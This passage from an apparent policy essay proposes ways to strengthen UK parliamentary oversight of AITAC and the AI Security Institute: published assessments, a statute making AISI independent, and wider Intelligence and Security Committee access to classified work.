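Published assessments would be the easiest remedy for the public to use. AITAC could release a short version of its main judgements twice a year. The agencies would worry about what to leave out, but Parliament already has a way to settle such arguments. In March 2026 the Intelligence and Security Committee examined a document that the Commons had demanded and decided what the government could remove before publication. When an agency wants a passage cut from the committee's own reports, it has to show how publishing it would cause damage, and three asterisks mark each cut. AITAC would still choose which subjects to assess, however, and might not choose GCHQ's own software.

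Putting AISI into law would do the most if the law also obliged developers to submit their models, but it would take the longest. To make AISI independent, the law would have to take it out of the Cabinet Office, let its director publish without a minister's approval, and include strict rules on conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that pays for AI research. Onwurah's September letter described this as a clear conflict of interest. A testing institute would lose much of its credibility if its chair did the same.

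Wider committee access could begin within weeks, because the Prime Minister and the Intelligence and Security Committee can change their memorandum without an Act of Parliament. In April 2020, ministers added the National Cyber Force, a military and intelligence hacking unit, to the committee's remit by letter. A new letter could add AISI's classified work and everything AITAC does, and let the committee hold closed sessions with a few cleared members of Byrne's committee. Those MPs could then compare AISI's test of the virus model with AITAC's advice. The Intelligence and Security Committee would need more technical staff and an office outside the Cabinet Office, and the new office will probably require legislation.

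Ministers should start with committee access because it is quick and cheap, and MPs who have seen the evidence would be better able to judge what a law on AISI should contain. Published assessments could follow within a year. None of these remedies would give the equality and employment regulators more staff who understand AI, but ministers could fund those staff from the next budget without waiting for the other changes.
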